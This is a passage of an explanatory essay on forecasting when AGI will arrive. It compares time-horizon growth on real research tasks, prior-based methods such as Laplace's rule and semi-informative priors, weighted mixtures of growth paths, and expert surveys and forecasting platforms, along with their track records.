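A forecaster who expects exponential growth can answer Naam that AI will soon do on real work what it does on benchmarks today, but Naam objects that this follows only if horizons on real work double as quickly as those on benchmarks. At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings and would take 20 months to make up, and a 41-fold gap would take 21. Naam accepts this arithmetic and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts implied.

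OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of this claim. Suppose the tasks of two to four hours take 2.8 hours and those of four to eight hours take 5.7, the geometric middle of each range. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two success rates for each month, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
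| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. At five points per doubling, it doubles every 3.7 months. Agents at OpenAI have therefore kept up with the benchmarks at 35% success and fallen only somewhat behind at 50%. They seem to have fallen far behind on the 80% horizon, which Naam's argument depends on.

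The 80% row is also the least reliable. It extends the curves from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so small changes in the data can change the result a lot. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% doubling time would be four and a half months instead of 19. OpenAI charts success for more task lengths than these two, which gives Naam a firmer basis for his estimate, but he is still measuring a growth rate over only four months.

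The tasks researchers delegated also changed during that time, probably by a lot, since each researcher was using 11 times as much agent working time in October as in May. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from this change. The change could also hide improvement, if researchers who trust the agents more give them harder tasks of the same length.

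The next table shows how much depends on this growth rate. It starts from Naam's 16-minute horizon in October 2026.

| Doubling time on real work | 80% horizon of a working month | 80% horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2029 | January 2031 |
| 8 months | December 2032 | May 2035 |
| 19 months | Mid-2041 | Early 2047 |

In the first row, the quick reply is right, and the horizon reaches a working month 21 months after the date for METR's 80% horizon. In the other rows the gap keeps growing, so a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay.

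There are reasons to expect a result between the first two rows. METR found that models improved about as fast on messier tasks, which favours a constant gap, although a computer could score even those tasks. However, reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best where a computer can check the answer. Work that takes months to judge, such as choosing a research direction, provides far less of this feedback. Better training methods could change that, but the benchmark trend can't be used to predict when.

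The evidence therefore supports a large gap much better than it supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening. A forecast for AI that can take over AI research should start from the horizon on real research. If the threshold is a month of an experienced researcher's work, adding nearly two years to the benchmark date is a reasonable minimum. OpenAI could help settle how much more to add by testing each new model on the same sample of past research tasks, so that its researchers no longer change the test as the agents improve.

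## Forecasts that do not rest on a single rate

According to estimates based on OpenAI's records, AI's time horizon on real research doubles every 4 months at one success rate and every 19 months at another. A forecaster who trusts neither figure can look for a method that doesn't start from the rate of AI progress.

### Counting the years without AGI

One such method starts from the fact that people have been trying to build AGI for a long time without succeeding. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what a run of failures implies about the next attempt. If n attempts have all failed, and every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, his rule of succession gives

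chance of success on the next attempt = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

chance of at least one success in the next m attempts = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

By the usual account, AI research began at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each of the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 counts as a failed attempt, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1 in 72, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 10 ÷ 81, or 12%.

The same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in 1957 and a 91% chance by the end of 1966. Treating every success rate as equally likely is far too optimistic for such a hard problem.

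Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps the idea but starts from a much lower chance. A forecaster can choose that starting chance, or prior, by looking at a reference class, meaning a group of comparable cases, such as other research fields with very ambitious goals. The prior is only "semi-informative" because it ignores how close today's AI seems to be. If the chance on the first attempt is 1 in k, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts becomes

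m ÷ (k + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. If k is 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 12% to 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%. With k at 300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's choice of k.

Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%. In his introduction, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, he defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He also tried counting attempts to build AGI in years of researchers' work or in computing power instead of calendar years.

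That choice matters a lot. Suppose research effort has doubled every seven years since 1956. Then half of all the work ever done on AI took place in the last seven years, and a year in the 1960s was a much weaker attempt than a year now. Every row of the table divides the past into 70 attempts and gives the first attempt a 1 in 300 chance of success.

| What counts as an attempt | Assumed growth after 2026 | Attempts in ten years | Chance of AGI by end of 2036 |
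|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | Not needed | 10 | 2.6% |
| A fixed amount of research effort | Effort stays at today's level | 69 | 16% |
| A fixed amount of research effort | Effort doubles every seven years | 118 | 24% |
| A fixed amount of research effort | Effort doubles every three years | 273 | 43% |
| A doubling of computing power | Computing power doubles every year | 10 | 2.6% |
| A doubling of computing power | Computing power quadruples every year | 20 | 5.1% |

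Only the calendar row avoids using a growth rate, because it assumes that a year of research in 1960 was worth as much as a year in 2026. The other rows still have the rate problem, since the forecaster has to predict how fast the inputs will grow.

The result also depends on the choice of scale. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Ten years of fourfold growth is 20 doublings, which gives only a 5% chance of AGI if each doubling counts as an attempt. But the same growth is a million-fold increase, so AGI by 2036 would be practically certain if an attempt were a fixed amount of computing power. There is also no good reason to use the same 1 in 300 whether an attempt is a year, a quantity of work or a doubling.

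A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's explanation of the method, calls the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. That is a fair description of research, which rarely succeeds or fails in a single year, but the method still works as a check on other forecasts. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance by 2030 should be able to say what evidence moved them so far from a prior of a few percent.

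Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimates how much computing power would match the human brain, then projects when that much will be available. According to Sarma and colleagues, the original median was around 2050, and analyses with newer data on computing power and algorithms moved the central estimate to around 2030. The model gets its threshold from biology, but the date still depends on how fast computing and algorithms improve. Modest changes in the biological estimates can also move the date by decades.

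### Several curves at once

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can use all of them and give each a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of paths to 2030, in which progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A forecaster can't get a date from this range without deciding how likely each path is.

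The next table does this with invented numbers. The middle columns show the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of each year if progress follows a given path. The last two columns combine these chances for two forecasters. One gives the accelerating, steady and slow paths weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the other gives them 45%, 10% and 45%.

| By the end of | Accelerating | Steady | Slow | Weights 30/40/30 | Weights 45/10/45 |
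|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 16% | 23% |
| 2030 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 28% | 37% |
| 2035 | 98% | 60% | 3% | 54% | 51% |
| 2040 | 100% | 90% | 12% | 70% | 59% |
| 2050 | 100% | 99% | 35% | 80% | 71% |
| 2070 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 92% | 87% |

Both forecasters have a median in 2035, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive around then. The forecaster with weights of 30/40/30 sees a 42% chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2040. The one with weights of 45/10/45 sees only a 22% chance, even though their median falls in that period, because they mostly expect AGI either within a few years or much later.

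The combined distributions are also lopsided. With weights of 30/40/30, the chance of AGI reaches 25% in mid-2030, 50% in early 2035 and 75% in early 2046. The first two dates are less than five years apart and the last two are eleven years apart, because AGI could take decades but can't arrive before today.

A mixture keeps the forecast from depending entirely on one curve, but the forecast now depends heavily on the weights, as it did before on the rate. Moving ten percentage points from the accelerating path to the slow one delays the median of the 30/40/30 mixture by about two and a half years and that of the 45/10/45 mixture by about five. Past data can't determine the weights very precisely, because the curves that matter most fit the data almost equally well.

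Part of a forecast's probability may not come from a trend in AI progress. *My AI Opinions* puts a 25% chance on arrival dates after 2045, partly to allow for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". That allowance is sensible, but we cannot determine from measurements of AI progress whether it should be 5% or 25%.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

A survey is also a mixture, but of respondents' forecasts instead of curves. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert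 gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers is larger, and its newest round came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 usable respondents. They answered in December 2024, before METR published its first time horizons. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. In the previous round, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes a large bias from non-response less likely but doesn't rule it out.

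In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines that beat people at every task, by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest round. They had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their dates don't account for wars or deliberate slowdowns.

The much later date for automating all occupations, 2098, shows a framing effect, in which nearly the same question gets a very different answer when worded differently. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the survey asks different people the two questions, so nobody has to reconcile the answers.

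Smaller changes to the question matter too. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks some researchers for the year when the chance will reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and others for the chance by a given year. Sarma and colleagues say that framing effects can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

An analyst then has to turn thousands of answers into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each respondent's three points and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement. For instance, if three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 90%, 20% and 1%, the average is 37% but the median is 20%.

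In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median, on the same assumption, was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without that assumption. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI is 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

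The institute also asked what share of the panel would say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described AI in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the answer isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance and is sure that everyone will recognise it if it happens. The most likely share of panellists choosing it is 0%, because it probably won't happen. The institute has since corrected how it describes those results. Its AGI question does ask for a probability, though the event is still the result of a vote among panellists.

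Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of users, sets concrete criteria for its questions so that it can settle them without a vote. Sarma and colleagues say its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions and probably make its dates earlier. They report that its median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In late July, the site listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI". Each date combined the forecasts of more than 1,800 users.

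A small survey from October 2026 uses an even looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when a system would handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said such a system already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those who think AGI is close must expect the breakthrough soon.

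| Who answered, and when | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews' researchers, October 2026 | A well-trained person's level on a wide range of tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Criteria for "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Criteria for the first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
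| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | All occupations can be automated | 2098 |

The dates span 70 years, but much of that range comes from differences between the questions, so an average would not be a date for any particular event. It is more useful to compare the same group's answers to the same question at different times, as in AI Impacts' HLMI series.

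That series also helps test an old complaint that experts place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks them. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a "moving horizon" bias, although the evidence for it comes from a limited set of predictions. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected HLMI in 45 years, and the figure fell to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The predicted date moved earlier, so the researchers weren't just repeating a conventional delay. But the latest two answers fall within the 15-to-25-year range, and the next few rounds will be a better test.

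### How these forecasts have fared

No AGI forecast has come true or failed clearly enough to show which method is best. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds none especially reliable. All five had moved their estimates earlier in recent years. Sarma and colleagues, in a review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, think this agreement between methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. But it does so only to the extent that the methods are independent, and people who answer surveys read the same news and study the same METR chart as people who bet on forecasting platforms.

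Forecasts of particular AI achievements are easier to grade. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%.

The institute's regular panel also seems to have underestimated progress, at least on METR's 80% time horizon. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's original long-run rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

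The experts also gave 2030 as the median year for an eight-hour horizon. At the same pace, the further 1.2 doublings from 3.4 to 8 hours would be complete by autumn 2027. The experts' answers imply that growth slows to one doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. They may have had a reason to expect a slowdown, or they may have extrapolated a trend for the near-term question and guessed at the other. The superforecasters' median of 2028 fits their own forecast for 2026 much better.

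By November, METR had estimated the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week. If their 80% horizon is a tenth to a fifth of that, as it was for earlier models, it should be between 4 and 8 hours. That would already exceed the experts' forecast for the end of 2026, and it might reach the level they expected in 2030.

Not every forecast has been too cautious. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, even as benchmark scores rose quickly. Its users may have decided that AI was further from the goal than they had thought, or that the site would apply its criteria more strictly, but we can't tell which from the date alone.

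Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus's probabilities have matched outcomes well on the questions it has settled, but that success on short-term questions doesn't guarantee success on unprecedented events. Real-money markets have the further problem that a bet on a date decades away ties up the bettor's money until then.

How much a surprising benchmark result should change an AGI forecast depends on what the forecaster thought the benchmark measured. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave fast progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance. Suppose they also thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 had a 30% chance if progress was fast and a 3% chance if it was slow. Their overall probability of a gold was then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%, or 8.4%, almost the same as the experts' figure. After the medal, their probability that progress is fast should rise to (0.2 × 30%) ÷ 8.4%, or about 71%.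 If they give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance when progress is fast and a 10% chance when it is slow, their forecast should rise from 20% to about 46%.

Another forecaster might also have given the medal an 8.4% chance, but thought the chance was the same whether progress towards AGI was fast or slow, because companies can train models on mathematics that a computer can check. The medal would surprise this forecaster just as much, but their forecast for AGI would stay at 20%.
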